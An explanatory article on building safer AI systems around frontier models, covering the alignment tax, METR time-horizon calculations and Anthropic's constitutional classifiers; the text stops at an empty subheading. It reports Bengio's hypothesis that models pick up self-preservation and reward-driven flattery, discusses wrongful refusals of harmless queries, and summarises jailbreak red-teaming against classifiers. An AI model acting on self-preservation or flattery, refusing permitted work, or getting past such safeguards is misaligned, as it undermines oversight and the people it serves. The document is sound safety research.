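# Building safe AI systems from frontier models: capability kept and risks inherited

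## The idea of building a safe system from frontier parts

A frontier model is one of the most capable general AI models at a given time. Developers who want a safer AI system can take such a model and filter its inputs and outputs, withhold tools, confine it to answering questions, or retrain it. Other researchers instead try to develop a different kind of AI whose safety comes from its basic design. Either kind of system has to compete with ordinary frontier models, which improve from one release to the next.

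A rival paradigm is a separately developed technology that has to reach frontier capability by its own progress. Its developers may borrow chips, data and published methods from the frontier companies, but each better frontier model raises the level of capability they have to reach. If the technology gains in a year what frontier models gain in eight months, for example, it falls another four months behind every year despite improving. After three years it trails by a full year more than it did at the start.

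By contrast, the builders of a system based on a frontier model can swap in a new model when one appears. Suppose that fitting and testing each new model takes them six months, and that the safety measure always removes the same fraction of the model's capability. If the frontier advances at a steady rate, the system will be about as many months behind it in year five as in year one. That could change if the safety measure removed a larger fraction of capability from stronger models, or if the company that makes the new model didn't release it in the form the builders need.

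### How developers make a frontier model

The safety measures available to a builder depend on how the model was trained. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, in *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* (2026), describes two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to imitate what people have written, along with related images and videos. For text, it learns to predict the next word across a large fraction of everything people have digitised.

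Pretraining produces a base model, which has broad knowledge but no settled habit of doing what a user asks. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) gives an example from GPT-3, a base model that OpenAI released in 2020. When asked in French for a short story about a frog who travels in time to ancient Greece, GPT-3 produced more requests for stories, as though the prompt had been one line in a list of writing exercises. That is a reasonable prediction of what might come next on a web page. Next-word training also partly explains why GPT-3 could produce untruthful or toxic text, as OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) acknowledged.

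Post-training is everything that comes after pretraining. Some of it is further imitation, using good answers that people write for the purpose. Much of the rest is reinforcement learning, in which the developer's software scores what the model does and adjusts its parameters to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Bengio distinguishes three uses of reinforcement learning. Developers reward a model for reaching checkable answers after a long private chain of reasoning. They reward it for completing tasks by acting over many steps, for instance with software tools, which is agentic training. They also reward it for behaviour that people rate highly, often using a second AI system to estimate the ratings people would give.

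Bengio hypothesizes that models acquire goals at every stage of training. The people who wrote the pretraining text had goals, so a model that imitates the text reproduces patterns of goal pursuit, including self-preservation. Reinforcement learning then strengthens whatever behaviour earned reward, and raters often reward flattery over truth. He offers this as a guess about what caused recent incidents of misbehaviour by AI agents. If he is right, a builder who starts from a base model inherits the imitated patterns, and one who starts from a finished agent also inherits the effects of reward.

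A builder can also put a finished model inside other software. A scaffold is code that calls a model repeatedly, gives it tools or information, and combines its outputs. A simple scaffold might ask the model for five answers to a question, have it criticise each, and return the one that fares best. An oracle is a system that only answers questions. If asked how to cut a factory's energy use, it returns a plan, and someone else decides whether to carry it out. That restriction applies to the whole system, and the model inside may have had a lot of agentic training. The term "non-agentic" is stricter and describes a system designed to answer or predict without pursuing any goals of its own, such as Bengio's proposed Scientist AI.

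### Where a safety measure can attach

A builder can intervene at five main points, from the outside of the finished model back to its first training run. The entries below are expectations based on how the parts fit together, and experiments may contradict them.

| Attachment point | Capability it should inherit | Access it needs | Risks it could carry over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter around the model | Nearly all, minus requests that the filter blocks by mistake | Ordinary paid access, with control over inputs and outputs | Any harmful output that the filter misses; the model's own tendencies stay as they were |
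| Limits on its data and tools | Knowledge and reasoning in full; tasks that need the withheld data or tools are lost | Ordinary paid access, with control of the software that connects the model to tools | Misuse of the tools that remain; bad or slanted advice |
| Question-answering scaffold | Most knowledge and reasoning; people must carry out any action | Ordinary paid access, with many calls for each answer | Deceptive or manipulative answers, including habits from agentic training |
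| Retraining from a base model | What pretraining taught; skills from post-training only if the builder recreates them | The base model's parameters, and computing power for training | Flaws and goals imitated from human text; dangerous knowledge |
| Changed pretraining | No trained parameters, only methods, software and reusable data | A full training run on the scale of a frontier developer's | Whatever the remaining data teaches, plus new flaws that nobody has yet looked for |

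A builder can combine several of these measures, and will probably want to. Measures further down the table act earlier in the making of the model and might remove more flaws, but what they require is harder to obtain. Anyone with an account can put a filter around a commercial model. Retraining requires the base model's parameters, so the builder needs the developer's agreement unless the parameters have been released publicly. Changed pretraining comes close to being a rival paradigm, since its builders reuse existing training methods but have to repeat the pretraining for each generation of models.

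How much frontier progress a builder keeps by retraining from the base model depends on which stage of training produced it. If new models improve mainly through better pretraining, the builder keeps most of the gains. If the gains come mainly from reasoning and agentic training, the builder loses most of them and must reproduce them safely at their own expense. A builder who instead filters the model or limits its tools keeps the gains in both cases, along with any new dangerous skills that came with them.

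### The alignment tax

Each of these measures has a drawback, which safety researchers call an alignment tax or safety tax. Alignment is the work of making an AI system act as people intend. An entry by markovial and Dakara on the AI Alignment Forum, a discussion site for researchers, counts developers' time, extra computation and lost performance as part of the tax. The tax can range from nothing, which leaves no reason to deploy the unaligned system, to all of the performance, which makes the aligned system useless. Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2017 article *Aligning an AGI adds significant development time* (AGI is artificial general intelligence) describes the drawback in terms of time. The Effective Altruism Forum's entry *alignment tax* lists the article as further reading.

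The alignment researcher Paul Christiano says that companies and governments can accept the tax or researchers can reduce it. He has put unusual weight on reducing it. AI Impacts' *Conversation with Paul Christiano* reports that he cares more than the Machine Intelligence Research Institute does about making aligned AI competitive with unaligned AI. The institute is more pessimistic than he is about aligning AI by methods like his.

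Christiano argues that safety alone is easy to achieve, since anyone worried about a dangerous AI can use a spreadsheet instead. He therefore compares a safe system with the possibly unsafe alternative. The further the safe system falls short, the stronger the pressure on everyone to risk using the other. If a safety method makes systems less efficient, a developer who adopts it alone becomes less competitive, so the method needs enforceable agreements both within and between countries. Christiano accepts that society could bear some loss of efficiency. But he would count a method as a success only if the share of resources spent on alignment falls towards zero as AI systems grow more powerful, and he wants methods that keep working when the underlying learning improves. He admits that these demands are severe and may be impossible to meet. The second is especially important for a system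 with a replaceable frontier component, because its builders intend to keep substituting stronger models under the same safety measure.

Askell and colleagues (2021), in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, made an early measurement of the alignment tax. They tested models of several sizes with and without a prompt designed to elicit helpful, honest and harmless answers. On one group of tests, the smaller models did significantly worse with the prompt, while models with 13 billion and 52 billion parameters did better. On Lambada, a word-prediction test, the prompt lowered scores slightly, by about the same amount at every size, and changing the format of the questions affected scores far more than the prompt did.

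Ouyang and colleagues (Christiano among them) measured the tax on capability more fully with InstructGPT, which they made from GPT-3. They first fine-tuned GPT-3 on example answers written by about 40 contract labelers. The labelers then ranked outputs, and the team trained a reward model to predict the rankings and used reinforcement learning to push the fine-tuned GPT-3 towards outputs that the reward model scored highly. Labelers preferred the full-sized result to plain GPT-3 about 85 per cent of the time, so their preferences showed no tax. But its scores fell on several public benchmarks: SQuAD and DROP, which test reading comprehension; HellaSwag, which tests whether a model can pick the most plausible continuation of a passage; and translation from French to English.

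The team reduced the performance loss by changing the training objective. The original objective was the reward model's score minus a penalty, with weight β, for drifting away from the fine-tuned starting point. They added a term, with weight γ, that favours assigning high probability to text from the pretraining data. Scores rose on all the affected tests and passed GPT-3's on HellaSwag, while labelers' preferences changed little. Scores still lagged behind GPT-3's on DROP, the second version of SQuAD and translation. Raising β instead was simpler but worked less well, because it cut the reward significantly and never fully restored scores on DROP and SQuAD.

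Ouyang and colleagues called this good news for low-tax alignment. They had a strong case on computing, since the final training run used 60 petaflop/s-days, under 2 per cent of the 3,640 used to train GPT-3. But the remedy required pretraining data, which outside builders working with somebody else's model often lack. The improvement in safety was also partial. InstructGPT invented facts in about 21 per cent of tasks where it should have kept to the supplied text, compared with 41 per cent for GPT-3, and when a user asked for toxic output, it produced much more toxic text than GPT-3 did.

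GPT-3 also had no reasoning training to lose. *Safety Tax* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested a 32-billion-parameter model that did, s1.1-32B. Reasoning training had raised its average score on three mathematics and science tests from 40.8 to 63.4 per cent, but had also raised the share of harmful questions that drew a harmful answer from 16.7 to 60.4 per cent. The team then trained the model on 1,000 safety examples. Examples with long reasoning before each refusal cut the harmful share to 30.8 per cent and the average test score to 56.3. Examples with almost immediate refusals cut the harmful share to 0.8 per cent, but the test score fell to 32.5, below its level before reasoning training. The safety training took only ten to fifteen minutes on eight chips, so the downside was almost entirely lost ability.

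Huang and colleagues concluded that the trade-off seems unavoidable when safety training follows reasoning training, and *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) includes the word "inevitably" in its definition of the tax. The experiments do not support so strong a word. On another 32-billion-parameter model, a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1, the longer examples lowered the science test score by only one point, though they also improved safety less. On a third model, LIMO32B, they lowered the score by eight points and left the harmful share slightly higher than before. Huang and colleagues suspected that examples resembling a model's own output do less damage, and *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) proposes rewriting safety examples for that reason.

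*SAVeR²* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) claims to remove the tax altogether. It defines the tax as the drop in a model's average score on harmless reasoning problems after safety training, or zero if the score does not drop. At each training step, the method computes one adjustment that would improve safety and another that would improve reasoning. Where the two conflict, it removes the part of the safety adjustment that works against reasoning. The paper reports no loss of general reasoning on models from 1.5 billion to 671 billion parameters, but its mathematical guarantee holds only to a first approximation, for small steps, and for the kinds of reasoning in the training mixture. Given the scattered results, *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation failures, sensibly recommends measuring safety and usefulness together on each model instead of assuming a loss in advance.

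### Two claims about such systems

The case for building from frontier parts assumes that when builders replace the component with a newer model, the whole system gains roughly what the frontier gained, after a delay that does not grow. The measurements above test this only indirectly, because each covers the models of one period. A safety measure that lowers one model's score by a few points could lower its successor's by much more. Better evidence would track the effect of the same safety measure across several generations of models and include the months that builders spend on access and testing.

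The other claim is that the system inherits its component's flaws and dangerous abilities, and that a measure that preserves most of the capability may preserve most of these too. Both claims can be true. In s1.1-32B, reasoning training led to higher test scores and more harmful answers. Safety training then removed nearly all of the harmful answers, but it reduced accuracy by more than the reasoning training had raised it. Builders would have good reason to give up the approach if that pattern held for stronger models and gentler methods, and to persist if they could find an attachment point that lets capability through without the worst of the flaws.

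## Calculating how far a safe design trails the frontier

Test scores are a poor way to compare a safe design with a frontier that keeps improving, because they cannot exceed 100 per cent. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, instead measures capability by the length of the tasks a model can complete. Task length has no upper limit, and for frontier models it has doubled repeatedly, so the gap between a safe design and the frontier is easy to calculate.

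*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the 50 per cent time horizon. METR times skilled people on tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, has an AI model attempt the same tasks, and fits a curve relating the model's chance of success to the time people took. The model's time horizon is the human completion time at which the curve crosses 50 per cent. It measures how hard the tasks are, not how long the model can work alone. AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

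### A constant loss and a constant delay

Suppose that the frontier's time horizon starts at H0 and doubles every T months. After t months it is:

H(t) = H0 · 2^(t/T)

Two numbers describe the safe design. The retained share, r, is its capability divided by that of the frontier model it is built on. The delay, L, is the number of months between that model's appearance and its safe use in the design. At time t the design therefore runs on a model from L months earlier and keeps a share r of what that model could do:

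S(t) = r · H(t − L) = r · H0 · 2^((t − L)/T)

Dividing S(t) by H(t) cancels both H0 and t:

S/H = r · 2^(−L/T)

Since t has dropped out, the ratio stays constant. The gap can also be put in months. The equivalent delay, D, is how many months ago the frontier stood where the safe design stands now, so H(t − D) = S(t). That makes 2^(−D/T) equal to r · 2^(−L/T), and taking logarithms to base 2 gives:

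D = L + T · log2(1/r)

With a doubling time of four months, the formulas give these results:

| Retained share (r) | Delay (L) | Design's horizon as a share of the frontier's | Equivalent delay (D) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | none | 0.75 | 1.7 months |
| 0.75 | 2 months | 0.53 | 3.7 months |
| 0.75 | 4 months | 0.375 | 5.7 months |
| 1 | 4 months | 0.5 | 4 months |

In this calculation, a safety measure that reduces the model's capability by a quarter leaves the safe design closer to the frontier than waiting four months for a measure that doesn't reduce capability.

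The gap in hours keeps growing even though the ratio is constant. METR (2026) put the horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 at just under 12 hours. If the frontier is at 12 hours, a design with r = 0.75 and L = 2 is at 6.4 hours, a gap of 5.6 hours. A year later, the frontier has doubled three times to 96 hours and the design has reached 51, a gap of 45 hours. How much this matters depends on the use. The design will soon be sufficient for a hospital that wants eight-hour tasks done safely, but a company competing to automate the longest tasks possible will be at the same disadvantage as before.

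This calculation assumes that the builder replaces the component continuously. If the builder replaces it only every six months, with L = 2 on the day of each replacement, the model is eight months old just before the next one. The ratio then falls from 0.53 to 0.19 between replacements.

Builders can narrow the relative gap only by raising the retained share r or shortening the delay L. The gap closes only when r reaches 2^(L/T), which is 1.41 for a two-month delay. r can exceed 1 if a good scaffold adds more capability than the safety measure removes, but this advantage disappears when competitors put the same scaffold around the newer, unrestricted model.

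A rival paradigm has its own doubling time, U. If it starts at a share q of the frontier, its relative position after t months is q · 2^(t/U − t/T), and here t does not cancel. Suppose it starts at one tenth of the frontier and doubles every seven months, the rate that METR's original paper found for frontier models since 2019. After two years it has grown nearly elevenfold, while a frontier that doubles every four months has grown 64-fold. The rival is then at about 1/59 of the frontier, and its equivalent delay has risen from 13 months to almost 24. To catch up, it would have to double faster than the frontier. With a doubling time of three months, it would need about 40 months.

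### How fast the frontier moves

The four-month figure is a round number from the middle of a wide range. When METR (2026) moved to a larger set of 228 tasks in January, it estimated the doubling time over three periods and found faster growth over the shorter ones. The last two columns apply each estimate to a design with r = 0.75.

| Period | Doubling time | Ratio with a 2-month delay | Ratio with a 6-month delay |
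|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196.5 days | 0.61 | 0.39 |
| Since 2023 | 130.8 days | 0.54 | 0.28 |
| Since 2024 | 88.6 days | 0.47 | 0.18 |

A given delay leaves a safe design further behind in capability when the frontier moves faster, because more doublings fit inside it. Six months contain just under one doubling at the slowest of these rates and just over two at the fastest. But a given proportional loss of capability equals fewer months of delay when the frontier moves faster. Losing a quarter of capability sets a design back by 2.9 months if the frontier doubles every seven months, and by 0.8 months if it doubles every two.

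A builder can use this calculation to decide how long to spend on adjustments. At a four-month doubling time, each further month of work cuts the ratio by 16 per cent, so the month is worth spending only if it raises r by at least 19 per cent, say from 0.75 to 0.89. At a two-month doubling time, the required gain is 41 per cent. Few safety measures reduce capability enough to make a gain that large possible, and a builder under competitive pressure will be tempted to cut testing instead. Time spent waiting for a company to release a model in a usable form, such as downloadable parameters, also counts towards L.

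The estimates depend on the choice of tasks. METR found a doubling time of 165 days since 2023 with its earlier task set and 131 days with the new one. The new set steepened the trend by lowering the horizons of two versions of GPT-4 by 35 and 57 per cent and raising that of GPT-5 by 55 per cent. In another January post, METR (2026) mentions a roughly sixfold rise in nine months, equivalent to doubling every three and a half months.

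By spring the strongest models were nearly too capable for the tests to measure. METR has warned on its tracking page since May 2026 that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with those tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated the evidence on 20 November. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, describes much longer and more open-ended tasks and continued exponential growth in some capabilities. Models did worse where success required judgement. METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, although newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 had moved from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above the bar" in a year.

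The doubling time may be getting shorter still. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR examined Anthropic's internal data between August and October 2026 and found that the company's own capability index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 per cent interval 1.5 to 2.8). If task length sped up by the same factor, a four-month doubling time would become 2.1 months, and the design with r = 0.75 and a two-month delay would fall from 0.53 to 0.39 of the frontier.

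That is very uncertain. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, and METR acknowledged that it may exaggerate real improvement and that growth in the comparison period may have been unusually slow. Anthropic also removed from the published report most of the evidence that METR considered most useful. The causes of the acceleration are disputed too. METR attributed about 80 per cent of it to the use of AI in research, with great uncertainty, and was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain it. Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, replies that much of Anthropic's acceleration came from catching up with the frontier, and cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of it. The cause matters to a builder because it affects how long the faster pace will last.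 If the cause is AI-assisted research, the pace could keep rising.

Naam mainly argues that benchmarks overstate what AI does at work. He calculates that AI agents succeed 80 per cent of the time on research tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting for unclear tasks and faulty tools, and about nine minutes at Google. Estimates extrapolated from METR's tests are 33 times as long for OpenAI and 41 times as long for Google. He also finds that the task length at OpenAI grew far more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations predict.

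A builder can use the success rates in OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) to make a rough estimate for work done at 50 per cent reliability. From March to October, agents' estimated success rose from 23 to 46 per cent on research tasks of two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 per cent on tasks of four to eight hours. Fitting METR's type of curve to those two bands gives a 50 per cent horizon of about 50 minutes in March and 2.2 hours in October, or a doubling time of five months. Two bands are a weak basis for a trend, and the mix of tasks may have changed. Still, the result suggests that the horizon can be far shorter on real work than on benchmarks, with a much smaller gap in growth rate, and only the growth rate enters the formula for D.

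AI capability may be improving more slowly outside programming and mathematics. Epoch AI, a research organisation, found recent acceleration on three measures concentrated in those two fields, which suit reinforcement learning because software can check answers automatically. A builder of a safe system for legal advice or scientific judgement should probably assume a longer doubling time than a builder of a safe programmer, and can therefore accept a longer delay.

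### Measuring the retained share

The percentages in most studies of the alignment tax cannot go straight into the formulas, because they compare success rates and r compares task lengths. METR's curve links the two. If a model has a 50 per cent horizon h, its chance of success on a task of length t is:

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

The slope β describes how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. With a slope of 0.6, the 80 per cent horizon is a tenth of the 50 per cent horizon, close to METR's result for Claude Opus 4.6.

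If a filter makes one in ten otherwise successful attempts fail, whatever the task's length, the design succeeds half the time where 0.9p = 0.5, and solving for t gives 0.69h. A 10 per cent loss of success therefore shortens the horizon by 31 per cent. The loss is much greater for a user who needs 80 per cent reliability. The design's 80 per cent horizon is only 31 per cent of the unfiltered model's, which at a four-month doubling time is a delay of 6.7 months, compared with 2.1 months at 50 per cent reliability. A builder should therefore state the reliability level when quoting r.

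Published horizons are too imprecise to calculate r by dividing one by another. In January, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.5's horizon at 320 minutes, with a confidence interval of 170 to 729 minutes. For Claude Opus 4.6, excluding publicly available tasks cut the estimate from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. The times humans need to complete the tasks are also uncertain, because METR had measured them for only five of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and estimated the rest. In March, METR corrected its statistical method, which lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20 per cent.

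Testing software can shift a model's score by as much as a safety measure might. METR ran the same tasks on its old testing system, Vivaria, and on a newer one, Inspect. GPT-4o's horizon fell from 9.2 to 6.0 minutes, while Claude Sonnet 4.5's rose from 122 to 164 minutes. Both changes were within the confidence intervals, but a builder who saw GPT-4o's drop after adding a filter would have calculated r as 6.0/9.2, or about 0.65.

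The remedy is to run the design and its unrestricted component on the same tasks, many times, with the same tools and budget. Errors in the human task times then affect both results and largely cancel. The same cancellation reduces the error in T. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reworked METR's analysis with uncertain human times and found that doubling times moved by less than 10 per cent in every variation, although the horizons themselves could move by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time could also change if METR gave harder tasks to more skilled people, a possible bias that the paper did not test.

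One problem is that equal ratios between time horizons don't always reflect equal differences in ability. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that 30-minute tasks are hardly more difficult for AI than two-minute tasks. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. An r of 0.1 could describe a modest loss of ability in the lower range and a severe one in the higher range.

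A builder can avoid this problem by calculating the equivalent delay from dates. They can run the safe design on a set of tests, find the past frontier model that it matches, and count the months since that model led. METR added GPT-5 to its tracking page in August 2025 and Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, so a design that matched GPT-5 when Opus 4.6 appeared would have had an equivalent delay of about six months. Stretching or compressing the difficulty scale changes r and T but not this delay, because the models keep the same order and dates.

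### Losses that grow with longer tasks

So far we have treated r as constant, which is the most favourable assumption in the calculation. Some safety measures remove a larger share of capability from stronger models because these measures act at every step of a task, and stronger models take on tasks with more steps.

Suppose a filter checks each action and wrongly stops one in a thousand. If the errors are independent and a wrongful stop ends the task, the filter leaves 0.999^100, or 90 per cent, of 100-step tasks unharmed, but only 37 per cent of 1,000-step tasks. If we combine this loss with METR's curve, again with a slope of 0.6, the retained share falls as the component improves. The table's last column assumes a four-month doubling time and no other delay.

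| Frontier model's 50% horizon | Tasks of that length with no wrongful stop | Retained share (r) | Equivalent delay (D) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 steps | 90% | 0.77 | 1.5 months |
| 1,000 steps | 37% | 0.30 | 7 months |
| 10,000 steps | 0.005% | 0.05 | 17 months |

The frontier would take about 27 months to get from the top row to the bottom one. Over that time, the safe design falls more than 15 months further behind, even though it uses frontier parts, while the rival paradigm in the earlier example would fall about 11 months further behind. The safe design is still ahead of the rival, at about 1/19 of the frontier compared with 1/72.

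The filter limits how long a task can be before the design fails half the time. Even a perfect model would fail half of all 693-step tasks, because 0.999^693 is about one half. Improving the other components can bring the design closer to that length but never past it. To keep r steady, the builder has to halve the rate of wrongful stops each time the frontier's task length doubles, which is every four months in this example. The builder could do this by making the filter more lenient, but it would then miss more harms.

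Real designs may do better than this. Wrongful stops could cluster in a few kinds of task, such as those involving chemistry or computer security, and rarely affect the rest. A design that lets the agent try another approach after a stop, or asks a person to approve the action, can turn a failed task into a slower one. The number of steps may also grow more slowly than task length, since METR notes that agents often write in one go what a person would write in several rounds. A builder can check this by plotting r against task length before the next model arrives. If the line slopes downward, the current model's r is a poor predictor of the next model's.

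Human review causes a similar problem by adding a fixed delay. Ten minutes of checking adds 17 per cent to a task that takes an hour. If a faster model does the same task in six minutes, the check adds 167 per cent, and the system completes fewer than four tasks an hour instead of ten. Even an infinitely fast model would complete only six. More reviewers can work in parallel, but that doesn't shorten the wait for any single result, and the wait matters most when each task depends on the last.

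Nobody can properly check in ten minutes what would have taken a person a week to produce, even though a ten-minute check takes up a smaller share of the total time as tasks get longer. If review time grows in proportion to the work, the reviewer still limits how much gets done. If it grows more slowly, the check becomes weaker with each new model, while the reduction it causes in r appears to shrink.

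### Cost

A safe design can match the frontier's task length and still lose customers on price. Suppose a scaffold or second model multiplies the computing cost of each task by m, and the price of a given level of capability halves every P months. The design then costs what the plain model cost P · log2(m) months ago. If prices halve every six months, a design that makes five calls where the plain model makes one is about 14 months behind on price. As prices fall, the design still costs five times as much, but the difference in dollars shrinks, while the gap in task length grows. When the plain model costs only a few cents per task, paying five times as much will not matter to many buyers.

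Human review doesn't get cheaper as the model does. At $150 an hour, a ten-minute review costs $25. If the model's work also costs $25, review doubles the total. If the model's cost falls to $2.50, the total is $27.50, which is 11 times the cost without review.

The halving time P is hard to estimate from actual spending, because people use more of a service when it improves or gets cheaper. The median researcher at OpenAI used $2,400 worth of agents a day at list prices in October 2026, 62 per cent more than in September, and the figure for the 90th percentile more than doubled to $23,000. These increases are consistent with steeply falling prices for any given task, but also with a move to more expensive models. They suggest that a safety measure's computing cost can matter even while unit prices fall. If a safety measure doubled the computation that the median researcher's agents needed,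 it would add $2,400 a day, which is a serious expense.

Whether users would pay it depends on how much the work is worth, and the evidence on that conflicts. The median OpenAI researcher said they would give up 30 per cent of their team's computing power to keep frontier coding agents for three months. METR's test of agents working alone suggested their work was worth less, according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*. METR compared the cost of human and AI improvements to a program for training a small language model quickly. It estimated that human work cost about $2,500 for each one per cent gain in speed, but called the figure very uncertain. It then let six AI models spend up to $10,000 a run and estimated the budget below which each was cheaper than people. The estimates ranged from zero to $3,300, and only GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 reached meaningful amounts.

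The agents in METR's test started from code that volunteers had already improved 78 times, so the task was harder than most work and few improvements were left to find. OpenAI's survey covered agents that assist people, and its respondents help to build those agents. A safe design that doubles computing costs could easily keep its users at OpenAI but lose its whole advantage over human labour on a task like METR's.

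## Putting filters and access limits around an unchanged model

A wrapper is software, or a second model, that a builder places around an unchanged frontier model to check or limit what goes in and out. It usually contains a classifier, a program that scores how likely each exchange is to be harmful. Wrappers now need much less computing than they did. Anthropic's 2025 classifiers added 23.7 per cent to the computing needed to run its Claude models. *Exstill* (2026), a paper that compares such systems, reports the company's estimate that the 2026 version adds roughly 1 per cent.

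### From written rules to a refusal

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes Anthropic's first version of these filters. The team starts with a constitution, a written list of rules about permitted and forbidden content. The one for chemical weapons, for instance, permits explaining high-school chemistry but forbids helping to purify restricted chemicals. A language model without safety training then writes example questions and answers of both kinds, and software translates and rephrases them for variety. The team trains other language models on these examples, mixed with ordinary harmless conversations, to distinguish permitted from forbidden content.

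Rules about permitted content keep a classifier from blocking a whole subject. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), which describes an open-weight classifier, lists legitimate contexts such as journalism, legal discussion and support for victims. The classifier's developers use the list to generate harmless examples that share the topic and vocabulary of harmful ones but differ in intent.

Anthropic's first version had one classifier for the user's prompt and another for the model's reply. The second scored the reply after every token (a word or part of a word), so that the system could stop a harmful answer partway through. After T′ tokens, the score estimates

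p(y = 1 | t1, …, tT′)

where y = 1 means that the whole reply, once finished, will be harmful. If the score passes a threshold, the system cuts the reply off. A lower threshold stops more harmful replies and also more harmless ones. Sharma and colleagues chose the thresholds that caught the most jailbreaks (prompts designed to get past a model's safeguards) while keeping wrongful refusals under fixed limits. On one set of multi-turn conversations, the limit was an increase of half a percentage point.

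Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, replaced this pair with a single classifier that reads each reply together with its prompt. It was harder to get past but needed 50 per cent more computing than the old pair. They made up for the extra computing by putting a check that needs less of it in front of the classifier. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) traces this idea to a 2001 system for detecting objects in images, in which a first layer that needed little computing rejected most candidates and left the doubtful ones to layers that needed more.

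In the final version, the cheap check is a linear probe. This is a simple formula applied to the model's activations, the numbers that the model computes internally as it produces each token. If ψ stands for those numbers, the probe's score is

z_probe = W·ψ + b

where the weights W and the constant b come from training on labelled exchanges. The system averages the score over successive tokens so that one odd word doesn't set it off. About 5.5 per cent of traffic scores high enough to go on to a second classifier, made from the small model Claude Haiku 4.5. The system then blocks or allows the exchange according to a weighted sum:

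z_final = 0.55 · z_probe + 0.45 · z_classifier

The probe adds almost no computation because it uses internal activations that the model has already computed. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that a probe on a 27-billion-parameter model needs about 377,000 operations per token, compared with 8 billion for a separate 4-billion-parameter classifier. The drawback is that harmful exchanges the probe misses never reach the second classifier.

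A probe needs the model's activations, which companies don't normally give to paying customers, and it needs retraining for each new model. An outside builder filtering a closed model will therefore need a separate classifier for all of the traffic, and the overhead is unlikely to be as low as 1 per cent.

### What the classifiers cost

Sharma and colleagues' prototype was hard to get past, but it refused about 44 per cent of traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service. For a later version, they wrote more rules about permitted content and recalibrated the thresholds, which brought the refusal rate to only 0.38 percentage points above the unguarded model's. Cunningham and colleagues ran the 2026 version on a month of traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, and it flagged 0.05 per cent of queries. That figure includes any queries it was right to flag, so the rate of wrongful refusals is lower.

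The table converts these rates into the retained share r and the equivalent delay D. It assumes that refusals fall at random on tasks the model would otherwise have completed, that METR's curve has a slope of 0.6, and that the frontier doubles every four months.

| Version | Traffic refused | Retained share (r) | Equivalent delay (D) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prototype, 2025 | 44% | 0.03 | 20 months |
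| Practical version, 2025 | 0.38% | 0.987 | 2 days |
| Production version, 2026 | 0.05% | 0.998 | 7 hours |

For most users the last two delays are negligible, but refusals aren't spread evenly across queries. Sharma and colleagues found the increase in wrongful refusals more noticeable on questions about chemistry. If all of the 2026 version's refusals fell on the 1 per cent of queries closest to the forbidden subjects, one in twenty of those queries would fail, and the people asking them would have an r of 0.84 and a delay of about a month. Wrongful stops also add up over long tasks.

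The fall from 0.38 to 0.05 per cent overstates the progress between versions. The first figure comes from 5,000 conversations, so it represents about 19 extra refusals, and the two classifiers used different constitutions. When Cunningham and colleagues compared designs on production traffic, the refusal rate was 0.073 per cent for the old design and 0.050 per cent for the new one. Two intermediate designs had lower rates, at 0.038 and 0.036 per cent.

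The saving in computing is much larger, as the final design used 3.5 per cent as much computing as the old one in the same comparison. If the price of a given capability halves every six months, an overhead of 23.7 per cent puts a design 1.8 months behind on price, and one of 1 per cent less than three days behind.

The classifiers' resistance to attack is less certain. Sharma and colleagues ran a competition with prizes of up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a method that works on nearly all questions in a dangerous field. About 183 active participants spent over 3,000 hours on ten forbidden questions, and no jailbreak they reported got answers to all ten with even half the detail of an unguarded model's. However, they were attacking the prototype that refused 44 per cent of traffic. The practical version faced only automated tests, in which it cut the success rate of jailbreaks from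 86 per cent to under 5 per cent.

Cunningham and colleagues gave the production version to human testers, who made about 198,000 attempts over an estimated 1,736 hours. They found one serious vulnerability, defined as a method that works on more than five of eight target questions. Testers of the older design had found 13 in 695,000 attempts. The new design has the lowest rate in the paper, but a single discovery is weak evidence that it is less vulnerable than the old one. If the two were equally vulnerable, 198,000 attempts would turn up 3.7 vulnerabilities on average, with about a 12 per cent chance of finding one or none. Experts working outside the competition also found universal jailbreaks for one of the intermediate designs, using automated tools and considerable effort. Builders can reasonably treat such a filter as a serious obstacle to misuse by amateurs, but they shouldn't assume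 it will stop determined experts.

### One model under two sets of safeguards

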